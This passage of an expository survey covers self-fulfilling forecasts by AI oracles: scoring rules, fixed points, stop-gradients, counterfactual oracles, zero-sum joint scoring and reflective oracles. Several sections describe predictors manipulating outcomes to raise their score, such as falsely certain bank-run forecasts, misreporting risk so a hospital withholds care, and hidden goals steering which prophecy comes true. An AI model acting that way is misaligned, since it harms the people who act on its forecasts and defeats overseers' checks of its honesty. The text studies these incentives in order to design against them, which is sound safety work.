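The error formula also limits how inaccurate the best report can be. If f is nowhere steeper than L, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits numerically for straight-line responses and found that the worst cases reach them for slopes up to 0.5. For instance, with a slope of 0.25 and a fixed point of 5/6, the best report under the quadratic score is 1. The event then has probability 0.875, so the error is 0.125, which equals L/2.

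A report can have a small error and still be far from the fixed point. For a contraction, the distance can be as large as the error divided by 1 − L. In one example from the paper, announcing p gives the event a probability of f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for p up to 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8 above that. The only fixed point is 0.8, where the quadratic score is 0.84. Announcing 0 gives the event a probability of 0.024 and scores 0.976, the highest of any forecast. The oracle therefore says that the event will not happen, which is nearly right, although the only exactly self-consistent forecast is 80%.

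### A bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues use the newspaper and the bank as an example with several fixed points. In their model, the probability of a run after the oracle announces p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The slopes of f there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64.

Suppose the newspaper announces each day the probability that its last announcement produced. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are below 1, so the announcements converge to either value from nearby, but they move away from 0.6, where the slope is above 1. From any start below 0.6, they eventually approach 0.1. For example, they go from 0.5 to 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410. From any start above 0.6, they approach 0.9, as when they go from 0.7 to 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759.

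An oracle that maximises the quadratic score announces none of these values.

| Announcement | Probability of a run | Quadratic score | Repeated announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.910 | converges to it from any start below 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.760 | moves away from it |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.910 | converges to it from any start above 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.946 | moves to 0.946, then towards 0.9 |

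The oracle scores highest at p = 1, where it announces that a run is certain and thereby makes one 94.6% likely. The false certainty lowers the score by only 0.054² ≈ 0.003, while the more predictable outcome reduces the other penalty from 0.09 to 0.051. On the low side, the oracle's best announcement is about 0.031, which leads to a run with probability 0.082 and scores 0.922.

The depositors' losses don't affect the oracle's score. Forecasting a certain run scores highest because the depositors in the model respond a little more predictably to very high forecasts than to very low ones. If they were slightly more predictable at the low end instead, the same oracle would reassure them by forecasting that a run was very unlikely.

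Changing to the logarithmic score makes the announcement less extreme, because that score penalises a confident mistake without limit. The oracle still chooses the run, but its best report is now about 0.973, which leads to a run with probability 0.937.

### Designing a better score

For a general smooth, strictly proper rule, the error formula becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p),

where G is again the honest score. A designer who wants accurate reports therefore needs a G whose slope G′ is small everywhere compared with its curvature G″. For yes-or-no events such functions exist. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, for which the ratio is 1/K at every p. The error is then at most L/K, and a large K makes it as small as the designer likes.

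However, the penalties for misreporting become extremely uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when L is 0.5, K has to be 50, and the score then penalizes a small misreport about 4,200 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. A model trained on this score would have almost no incentive to forecast well near 1/2. The paper proves that under any rule with such a guarantee, the penalty for a misreport varies across the interval by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

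A nearly honest oracle also favors some fixed points over others. Because G is convex, the highest honest score always belongs to the lowest or the highest fixed point. In the bank example, the exponential rule with K = 125 keeps the error below 0.01, and the oracle announces about 0.913, just above the upper fixed point. Under the mirror-image rule, which replaces p with 1 − p, it announces a value close to 0.1. So to choose between the rules, the designer would have to know in advance which outcome is bad.

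With three or more outcomes, even near-honesty cannot be guaranteed. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. If the oracle reports r and the true distribution is q, its expected score is the height, above q, of the plane that touches the surface at r. This plane is level along the contour line of G through r, so a sideways error, one that displaces the report from the truth along the contour, has almost no effect on the score. If people respond to sideways errors in a way that moves the truth to where G is higher, the oracle raises its expected score by making those errors.

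With only two outcomes, a report can err in just two directions, and the designer can penalise both. With three, it can also err along a contour line of the scoring rule, and for every rule there is an f that leads to such errors. The proof shows that, for small L, no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.013L, which is a small bound. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of arbitrarily accurate reports but leaves open how large the errors usually are.

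Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors by simulating predictions of five outcomes under the quadratic score. They drew 1,000 linear responses at random. Each response had five probability distributions over the outcomes, one for each outcome the oracle could announce with certainty. A less certain announcement produced a mixture of these distributions, weighted by the announced probabilities. They computed the best report and the fixed point for 948 of the responses; for the other 52, the computation did not finish within two minutes.

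The best report was on average 0.100 from the distribution it produced and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as the Euclidean distance between lists of five probabilities. Moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another produces an error of about 0.1. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the oracle had more influence (correlation 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from a uniform distribution (correlation 0.41). Nobody knows how real responses to an oracle would compare with these random ones, which give the oracle a good deal of influence.

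### Treating the outcome as given

The oracle misreports because it adjusts its announcement and the resulting probability together. It could instead hold the probability fixed while it adjusts the announcement, then update the probability and repeat. In machine learning, the step of holding the probability fixed is called a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing how the score changes.

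Under the quadratic score, the derivative then loses its second term and becomes

2(f(p) − p).

The remaining gradient is zero only at fixed points, and elsewhere it points from p towards f(p). The missing term, (2p − 1)f′(p), was the reward for influencing the outcome.

The two derivatives can have opposite signs. When the oracle in the bank example announces 0.55, the full derivative is about +0.10, and following it uphill leads to 1. With the stop-gradient, the derivative is −0.024, and small steps lead down to 0.1. From 0.7, both lead up, but the stop-gradient version settles at 0.9. The stop-gradient removes the false certainty but does not favour the harmless fixed point. Whether the oracle ends at 0.1 or 0.9 depends on where it starts, since both have the same score.

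Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the stop-gradient as a game between two players. A reporter chooses p and receives S(p, q), and a modeller chooses q and receives S(q, f(p)). The reporter does best with p = q and the modeller with q = f(p), so the Nash equilibria are exactly the points where p = q = f(p). Each fixed point is also performatively stable in the sense of the last section. In the bank example, announcing 1 is not an equilibrium, because the modeller would answer 0.946 and the reporter would then want to announce 0.946.

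The result depends on the players choosing simultaneously. If the reporter moves first and knows how the modeller will respond, it chooses the p that maximises S(p, f(p)), which is 1 again.

An oracle might come to work like the reporter and modeller without anyone programming it to. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe a model trained only on historical data. It may learn an accurate picture of the world and learn to match its predictions to that picture, but it gains nothing in training by influencing outcomes, because they have already happened. If its users later ask about events that its answers affect, and it understands that effect, it has to make its prediction agree with its picture of the world, and the two agree only at a fixed point. How it would do this depends on what it learned.

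### Which training methods keep the stop-gradient

Most supervised learning applies the stop-gradient automatically. The oracle announces p, an outcome y occurs, and the training algorithm computes how S(p, y) would change if p changed and y stayed fixed. Because y is a recorded number, the calculation ignores how p affected it. Averaged over outcomes, the update equals the stop-gradient derivative. The same is true of training on batches of outcomes or on the average loss over past predictions.

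With policy gradients, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the oracle tries different announcements at random, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. These include announcements that score well by changing the outcome. Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible announcement and picks the one with the highest estimate, also reinforces such announcements. In the bank example, the estimates would approach 0.910 for announcing 0.9 and 0.946 for announcing 1, so the oracle would end up announcing 1.

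The stop-gradient can also disappear without anyone changing the oracle's own training rule. Suppose that engineers try many learning algorithms, or many settings of one algorithm, and keep whichever accumulates the highest score over a long trial. This outer search compares total scores, including whatever part comes from influencing outcomes, so it favours algorithms that exert influence. (A later section describes experiments that looked for this effect in trained learners.)

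Oesterheld and colleagues mention a possible repair for cases where the algorithm cannot differentiate the score. It borrows from decoupled approval, a method in which the algorithm independently draws the action the system takes and the action it asks people to evaluate. For an oracle, this would mean scoring a report other than the one it published, so that the published report's influence on events gives the scored report no systematic advantage.

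They also consider prediction markets, in which many traders submit forecasts and the public sees a weighted average. A trader whose forecast has weight w in the average has a fraction w of the influence, and in equilibrium the trader's error under the quadratic score is at most wL/2. With L = 1 and a weight of 1%, this bound is 0.005. If every trader has a small weight, the market's forecast is therefore nearly self-consistent, but a single trader with a large weight can prevent this.

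In no-regret learning, the forecaster's average score comes to match that of the best alternative. The result depends on which outcomes are used to score the alternatives. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a version that uses the outcomes that actually occurred. In that version, a forecaster has no regret exactly when its average error goes to zero, though it may keep switching between fixed points. If each alternative is instead scored on the outcomes it would itself have caused, avoiding regret requires giving the best-scoring report, even if that report is falsely certain.

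All this concerns what training rewards. As the same paper acknowledges, a trained model may still pursue a different objective on questions unlike those in training.

### Would a predictor look for a fixed point at all?

In October 2019, Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine whose makers begin to worry that it will cause the events it predicts. Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that an ordinary predictor would not do this by default, and offered a prize for a good counterargument.

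The argument is that a predictor's model of the world may include a machine that makes predictions, but nothing identifies that machine as the predictor itself. The predictor would have to learn about it by observation, much as people have to study brains to find out how they work, even though they have brains themselves. The predictor also cannot use its answer as an input, because it doesn't have the answer until it finishes computing. On this view, a predictor would search for self-consistent answers only if someone wrote special code for that.

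Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that training favours simple models. A predictor that has to model itself would store the same information twice, in its prediction machinery and in its world model. A simpler model would use the machinery for both purposes, and so treat the predictor in its world model as itself. John_Maxwell answered that training data rarely describe the model being trained, and that a model can predict its own outputs without recognising them as its own.

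Lukas Finnveden replies that if the predictor's answers affect the outcomes used to train it, training will select a version that finds fixed points, because it makes better predictions than one that doesn't. This argument doesn't require the predictor to recognise itself. The stop-gradient analysis partly supports it. Supervised updates push each answer towards the probability it produces, so training can arrive at self-consistent answers even if the predictor has no concept of itself. But those updates don't reward choosing the more predictable fixed point, which requires one of the methods that lose the stop-gradient.

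Finnveden agreed that the problem would probably not arise if developers trained the predictor only on data it could not affect and then froze it. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, qualifies this conclusion by describing how even a predictor with no self-awareness could end up at a fixed point.

One way is repeated use, where the newspaper carries out the iteration by asking the same question every day. Suppose a frozen predictor estimates from historical records that the bank has a 0.3 chance of a run. Once the newspaper prints this, the chance becomes 0.246. If the newspaper asks again, and the predictor's data now include its own announcement, it answers 0.246. The next answer is 0.195, and the sequence approaches 0.1.

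Another way requires only that the system believe some other predictor is always right. A system that forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising the implausible parts would reject any draft in which this predictor is wrong. It might keep revising until the predictor's announcement matches the events that follow from it. John_Maxwell later doubted that this would always happen, since fixing one part of the story can spoil another.

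A predictor might also simulate itself, with the simulated copy simulating another, until one copy runs out of computing power and returns a default answer. Each copy above it then applies f once to the answer from the copy below, to work out what would follow from that answer.

Demski added that people become more predictable if they regularly ask the machine what they are going to do and tend to follow its answer. The machine learns the pattern, and its later answers reinforce it.

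None of these processes compares the scores of different fixed points. In the bank example, they would therefore lead to 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where they started, rather than to announcing that a run is certain.

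## Choosing among several self-consistent answers

Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A low forecast drives away money and effort, while a high one attracts them. In an example from Heitzig, the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if the oracle announced them. All three are honest in the sense of the last section, so instructing the oracle to be honest does not settle which one it should give, even though the start-up's chances depend heavily on that choice.

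Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even an AI that only tries to predict correctly would be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies, and that a hidden goal could influence which one it chooses. Checking the AI's accuracy would not expose the goal, because any of these prophecies would come true if the AI made it.

An oracle could choose among self-consistent answers by giving whichever is best for people. Rubi and Johannes object in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this brings back the problem oracles were supposed to avoid. If a trusted oracle can make share prices rise or fall by predicting that they will, choosing the better forecast requires knowing what is good for people, just as acting in the world directly would.

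### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) replaces the question with one that has a single answer. In its design, the counterfactual oracle, a mechanism occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the erased answer. When the answer isn't erased, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

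Let I be 1 if the mechanism erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward for announcing x when the outcome is y is

I · S(x, y),

where S is a proper scoring rule. Only erased answers affect the expected reward, and an erased answer cannot affect the outcome. The usual assumption behind proper scoring rules therefore holds again, and the best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. There is one such number, however many self-consistent answers there are.

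*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that could talk its users into releasing it. Such an oracle has no reason to do this as long as it cannot manipulate the automated scoring.

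They trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, a company makes a fixed profit c. If the oracle publishes a forecast p, the profit becomes 0.7c + 0.6p. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. For a company with c = 6, the trained oracle publishes 6 and the company makes 7.8. Because the response is a contraction, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, 10.5, which this oracle never gives.

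In *Contest*, a post that offered prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong concedes that a counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world its readers do not live in. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions for the same reason. In Heitzig's model of the start-up, success has probability 0.4 if the founder hears nothing. A counterfactual oracle therefore answers 0.4, but once people have read that answer, the probability is 0.31.

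For warnings, though, the world in which the oracle's answer is erased may be the right one to ask about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A forecast of what happens if nobody takes precautions helps people decide whether to take them. The paper also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model, so operators need not discard real answers.

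In the original design the oracle learns only from erased answers, which makes training slow and expensive. Somebody also has to find the true answer to each erased question. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment even when the forecast is erased. The doctors must not ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do something like this anyway, by rephrasing any important question until they get a reply.

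Separate companies could cause the same problem without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's prediction excludes the effect of its own answer but includes the effect of people reading the other's. If the two give the same answer, that answer must be self-consistent, so the ambiguity among self-consistent answers returns.

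Evan Hubinger and colleagues conclude in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a predictor probably has to make its predictions about a world with no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes, who also worked on that paper, had warned in their earlier post that a world without oracles would differ so much from the real one that forecasts about it would be of little help with, for example, AI policy. Nobody knows how to train a predictor to do this either, since erasing an answer doesn't produce data from such a world.

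### Asking what each answer would cause

LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, is developing the Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training it on questions of the form "if you were to answer q, how likely would the event be?", for many values of q.

In the notation of the last section, the predictor learns the function f and does not have to solve f(q) = q. That equation may have several solutions, but f(q) has only one correct value for each q, so the predictor does not have to choose among them. Unlike an erased answer, f(q) describes a world in which people have read the forecast.

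*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses separate code, called the Scaffold, to decide which q to release. The Scaffold looks for values with f(q) = q and chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If it finds none, it can release a value for which f(q) is close to q. The consequences of a released answer never feed back into the current training run, although engineers may record them as data for a later one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest instead picking the self-consistent answer that commits least about the future.

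Choosing by predicted harm would favour the forecast of 0.1 over 0.9 in the bank-run example. But it also requires a definition of harm, so the objection from Rubi and Johannes applies. Bengio and colleagues accept that defining harm is very difficult. An advantage of their design is that others can see the choice and dispute it.

The choice also relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not reward those errors. They have not shown this for specific cases, and they set aside harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause. A choice between two self-consistent forecasts can depend on a single comparison, so one wrong estimate could lead to choosing the worse one.

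### Letting the reader choose

A forecast changes events only through what its readers do. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, therefore asks for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. Once the action is given, the forecast has no effect on the outcome, and the reader can pick the action with the best predicted result.

Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is self-consistent, since any forecast above 70% leads to a risk of 20% and any other to a risk of 90%. An oracle that maximises its score announces exactly 70%, which is as close as it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, so the patients don't receive it. If the hospital instead receives two honest forecasts, 90% without extra care and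 20% with it, it can choose to give the extra care.

A single predictor has a reason to spoil this arrangement by claiming that the risk with extra care is above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody tests the false claim. The predictor is scored only on its accurate forecast of a 90% risk without the care, and it can expect a better score because that outcome is more predictable. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

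Hudson gets around their result by using at least two predictors. With two, each one's score is its ordinary score minus the other's:

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q),

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the chosen action, q is the true distribution after that action, and s is a strictly proper rule. If both predictors are honest, both score zero whatever the reader does. Steering the reader towards a more predictable action then gains a predictor nothing, because the other predictor benefits equally.

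An example from Othman and Sandholm shows the difference. The reader wants an event that has probability 0.5 after action A and 0.25 after action B. Under the logarithmic score, a single honest predictor has an expected score of −0.693, because the reader chooses A. By falsely claiming that A gives only 0.2 while reporting B honestly, the predictor gets the reader to choose B and raises its expected score to −0.562.

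Suppose there is also a second, honest predictor, and the reader believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The honest predictor still reports 0.5 for A, so the reader chooses A and the liar's expected score is −0.223. Exaggerating the merits of B also fails. If the liar claims that B gives 0.6, the reader chooses B, but the honest predictor's forecast for B is more accurate and the liar's expected score is −0.253.

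Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this arrangement, the reader takes the best action and the predictors give honest forecasts for it. Their forecasts for the other actions may be wrong unless the reader sometimes takes those actions at random. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only this zero-sum form works. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the same incentive by accident.

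Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with high predicted value. The training deliberately rewarded manipulation by including the effect of each forecast on the decision in the gradient. Without any remedy, models became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker did better.

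A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared two zero-sum methods with ordinary training in which the gradient ignored how predictions affect the decision. One method scored a model against an identical copy of itself and did about as well as the ordinary training. The other scored the model against slightly different predictions of its own, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. This second method removed more of the manipulation, and faster.

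The theorems assume that all the predictors have the same information, although the models in the experiments also behaved well when their predictions differed. The list of actions must also be detailed. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what the diner orders. Hudson shows that a search that repeatedly halves the list can handle very many actions. A more serious limit is that the method needs someone who can choose the action. A hospital can do this, but the depositors in the bank-run example each decide separately, and the newspaper cannot choose for them.

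### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so neither the oracle nor the reader chooses among the answers. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. The set should at least contain the probability that results from announcing it, so that f(C) is a member of C. The natural proposal is to report the smallest such set.

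The start-up example shows that such a set need not exist. Announcing {0.1} makes the probability 0.1, so {0.1} contains its own reaction, and so does {0.9}. A smallest set would have to be a subset of both, but the only such subset is the empty set, which cannot contain its reaction. The oracle would have to choose between {0.1} and {0.9}, which is the original problem. The whole interval [0,1] always contains its own reaction, but announcing it gives the founder no information.

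Heitzig's repair takes account of how people use a range. An investor who hears several values may settle on some of them and act as if the oracle had announced only those. So the rule collects the reactions to every subset of the answer:

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The oracle must report a set C with F(C) = C. Each value in C would result from reading the report as some subset of C, and every such reading would result in a value in C. The empty set counts as a subset, and f(∅) is the baseline, the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer.

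A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). F is therefore order-preserving on the subsets of [0,1], which form a complete lattice, so it has a least fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The empty set is a subset of both {0.1} and {0.9}, so either set would have to contain the baseline, which here is 0.4, to be a fixed point. Neither does, so the clash between them disappears. If the answer has no effect on events, the least fixed point is the ordinary forecast.

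To compute an answer, Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint m of the announced range, and that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the outcome back towards the baseline. If w is the width of the range and g(p) is the reaction to a single forecast p, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4.

The function g has fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated announcements converge to 0.1 or 0.9 from nearby and move away from 0.8. The search for the least fixed point begins with the empty set and applies F repeatedly:

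1. The only subset of the empty set is itself, which gives {0.4}.
2. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.308, so the next set is {0.308, 0.4}.
3. Announcing 0.308 alone leads to 0.227, and announcing both values leads to 0.273, so the next set has four members.

The sets keep growing and approach a limit that contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points from there up to 0.40. The limit includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The baseline is below 0.8, so the search moves down towards 0.1 and never finds the optimistic answers.

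The values in an infinite sequence of steps can approach a limit without reaching it, so Heitzig restricts the answers to closed sets, which contain their limits. If f is continuous, one infinite sequence is then enough. The oracle could also be restricted to intervals, in which case it would report 0.10 to 0.40 in this example. Heitzig proves that, under some conditions on the reactions, the interval runs from the baseline to the value that repeated announcements would reach starting from it.

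### What the set-valued answer costs

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest fixed point that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the start-up it is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90, which is little help to a founder deciding whether to leave her job. The two versions also have different effects on the start-up, as Heitzig's formula shows:

| Announcement | Probability of success afterwards |
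|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 (the counterfactual answer) | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |

So the designer's choice between the two versions nearly doubles or halves the founder's chances. But the designer makes this choice once, for all questions, and cannot easily tailor it to one start-up. This gives the designer much weaker influence than an oracle would have if it chose separately for each question. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

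Heitzig suggests that the Scientist AI's Scaffold could use the least fixed point to choose among self-consistent answers without any judgement about harm. To do this, the Scaffold would have to release a set instead of the single number it currently releases.

The rule also needs a trustworthy estimate of f for every set the oracle might announce, including the empty one. A small error in the baseline can greatly change the resulting interval. With the same g, a baseline of 0.79 gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.90. A predictor with the goal of making the start-up succeed could produce the higher interval by shifting one estimate by 0.02.

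Computation is a smaller obstacle. A set of 20 values has more than a million subsets, but if the ends of an interval are rounded outwards to two decimal places, there are only finitely many possible answers, so the search must end.

Heitzig would train the predictor on accuracy alone and keep any learning signal from passing back through the choice of fixed point. But only the set that the oracle announces can be checked against an outcome, and Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the other sets as an open question. Occasional erasures, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, would provide data on the baseline but not on unannounced sets.

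## Agents that predict one another

The depositors in the bank-run example react to a forecast in a fixed way, which an oracle can learn. An agent facing another agent has a harder problem, because the other's behaviour depends on what it expects the first to do. Game theorists usually deal with this by assuming the agents play a Nash equilibrium, which exists by Kakutani's theorem.

### Equilibrium in matching pennies

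In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Let p be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and q the probability that the second does.

The first player wins with probability q by choosing heads and 1 − q by choosing tails, so the best reply is p = 1 if q is above 1/2, p = 0 if q is below 1/2, and any p if q is exactly 1/2. The second player wants the choices to differ, so the best reply is q = 0 if p is above 1/2, q = 1 if p is below 1/2, and any q if p is exactly 1/2.

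Let F(p, q) be the set of all pairs (p′, q′) in which p′ is a best reply to q and q′ is a best reply to p. Kakutani's conditions hold:

- The pairs (p, q) form a square, which is compact and convex.
- F(p, q) is never empty, because at least one action is best against any strategy.
- F(p, q) is convex, because any mixture of best replies is also a best reply.
- F has a closed graph, because expected winnings change continuously with p and q, so a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit.

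Some pair (p, q) therefore belongs to F(p, q). Each player's strategy in that pair is a best reply to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for any finite number of players and actions, which proves Nash's theorem.

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. If q were above 1/2, the first player would choose p = 1 and the second would respond with q = 0, contradicting the assumption. The other cases fail in the same way. At the equilibrium, neither player would do worse by choosing differently, so, as with the indifferent drivers at the bridge, the theorem gives no reason to expect exactly these proportions.

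### Programs that simulate each other

Suppose the players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time that can read each other's source code. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that the two programs cannot both predict each other and act on their predictions. If the first program plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first program predicts that too and so plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads.

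If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. The economist Ken Binmore described this difficulty in 1987, when he argued that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

The same problem arises outside matching pennies. Suppose a program P could read any program and always correctly report what it would output. We could then write a program that runs P on its own source code and outputs the opposite. P would be wrong about that program, so P cannot exist. Having P report a probability does not avoid the problem, since the new program can output 0 if the report is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The output then jumps at 1/2, and the same kind of jump left the traffic service without an accurate announcement.

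Computability theorists often study what programs could do with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. (This is unrelated to oracle AI.) A halting oracle, for example, determines whether an ordinary program ever stops. A program with a halting oracle could predict every ordinary program, but in general it could not predict another program that uses the halting oracle.

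### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues define an oracle that programs can ask about other programs that use the same oracle. A question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, a reflective oracle follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, it answers no.
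- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 1, which would make 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no with probability 1, which would make 1 − x equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore x = 1/2.

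The oracle sometimes has to randomize with unequal odds. If the program queries it about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the program must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle must return yes 70% of the time.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists treats all programs at once. It describes a candidate oracle by two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list, query(M, p), gives the probability of a yes to each question. The other, eval(M), gives a supposed probability that each program outputs 1. The proof then says which new lists, query′ and eval′, are permitted replacements for the old ones:

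1. If eval(M) is above p, then query′(M, p) is 1. If it is below p, query′(M, p) is 0. If the two are equal, any value is allowed.
2. If M halts at its next step, eval′(M) is 1 or 0 according to its output.
3. If the next step of M is an ordinary calculation that leaves it in state N, eval′(M) is eval(N).
4. If the next step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, eval′(M) is the average of eval over the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For a question, query supplies these probabilities.

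The permitted replacements always form a non-empty, closed and convex set, and the rule has a closed graph. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan proved in 1952, therefore gives a pair of lists that is a permitted replacement for itself. At this fixed point, for every program M that always halts, eval(M) is the true probability that M outputs 1, which can be shown by following M step by step. If a program may run forever, the fixed point can divide the probability that it never halts between the outputs 0 and 1 in any proportion.

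### Maximisers with an oracle play Nash equilibria

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without simulating anyone. Let U(1) and U(0) be the expected utilities of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, the utilities might be 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0, which pays $20. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is fine.

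E can describe a world that contains other agents of the same kind. This causes no infinite loop, because each agent asks the oracle only one question and then acts. In matching pennies, with heads as action 1, the formula for the first player gives q, so the first player asks whether q is greater than 1/2. The second player asks whether 1 − p is greater than 1/2. Because p and q are also the probabilities that the oracle answers yes to the first and second questions, the only consistent values are again p = q = 1/2. All the randomness comes from the oracle.

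In general, the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively, and for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle produces it. The players are ordinary parts of the environment that consult the oracle, so there is no need to list them separately, as there is in game theory.

Conversely, any method for finding Nash equilibria can compute part of a reflective oracle. For a finite set of n programs that ask the oracle only about one another, at most B times each, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give valid oracle answers. For the program that does the opposite of its predicted output, the game has three players: one whose strategy is the oracle's answer, one who supplies the program with a copy of that answer, and one whose payoffs ensure that the copy is accurate. A later section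 discusses how much computation this requires.

### The converse Lawvere problem

An agent that reads another agent's code and then cooperates with some probability can be treated as a function from agents to numbers between 0 and 1. In 2017 Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space of agents in which every continuous function of this kind belongs to some agent. Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from the existence of such a space, and Garrabrant called the question of whether one exists the converse Lawvere problem. McCallum later showed that no such topological space exists, so the answer to this version of the question is no.

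*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) solves a version of this problem that replaces "continuous" with "computable with a reflective oracle". Programs are numbered, and every such computable function from these numbers to probabilities matches the output probabilities of some program. Programs that never halt would leave gaps in the list, so the proof replaces each one with a program that always halts and uses the oracle to narrow down an output probability by repeated halving.

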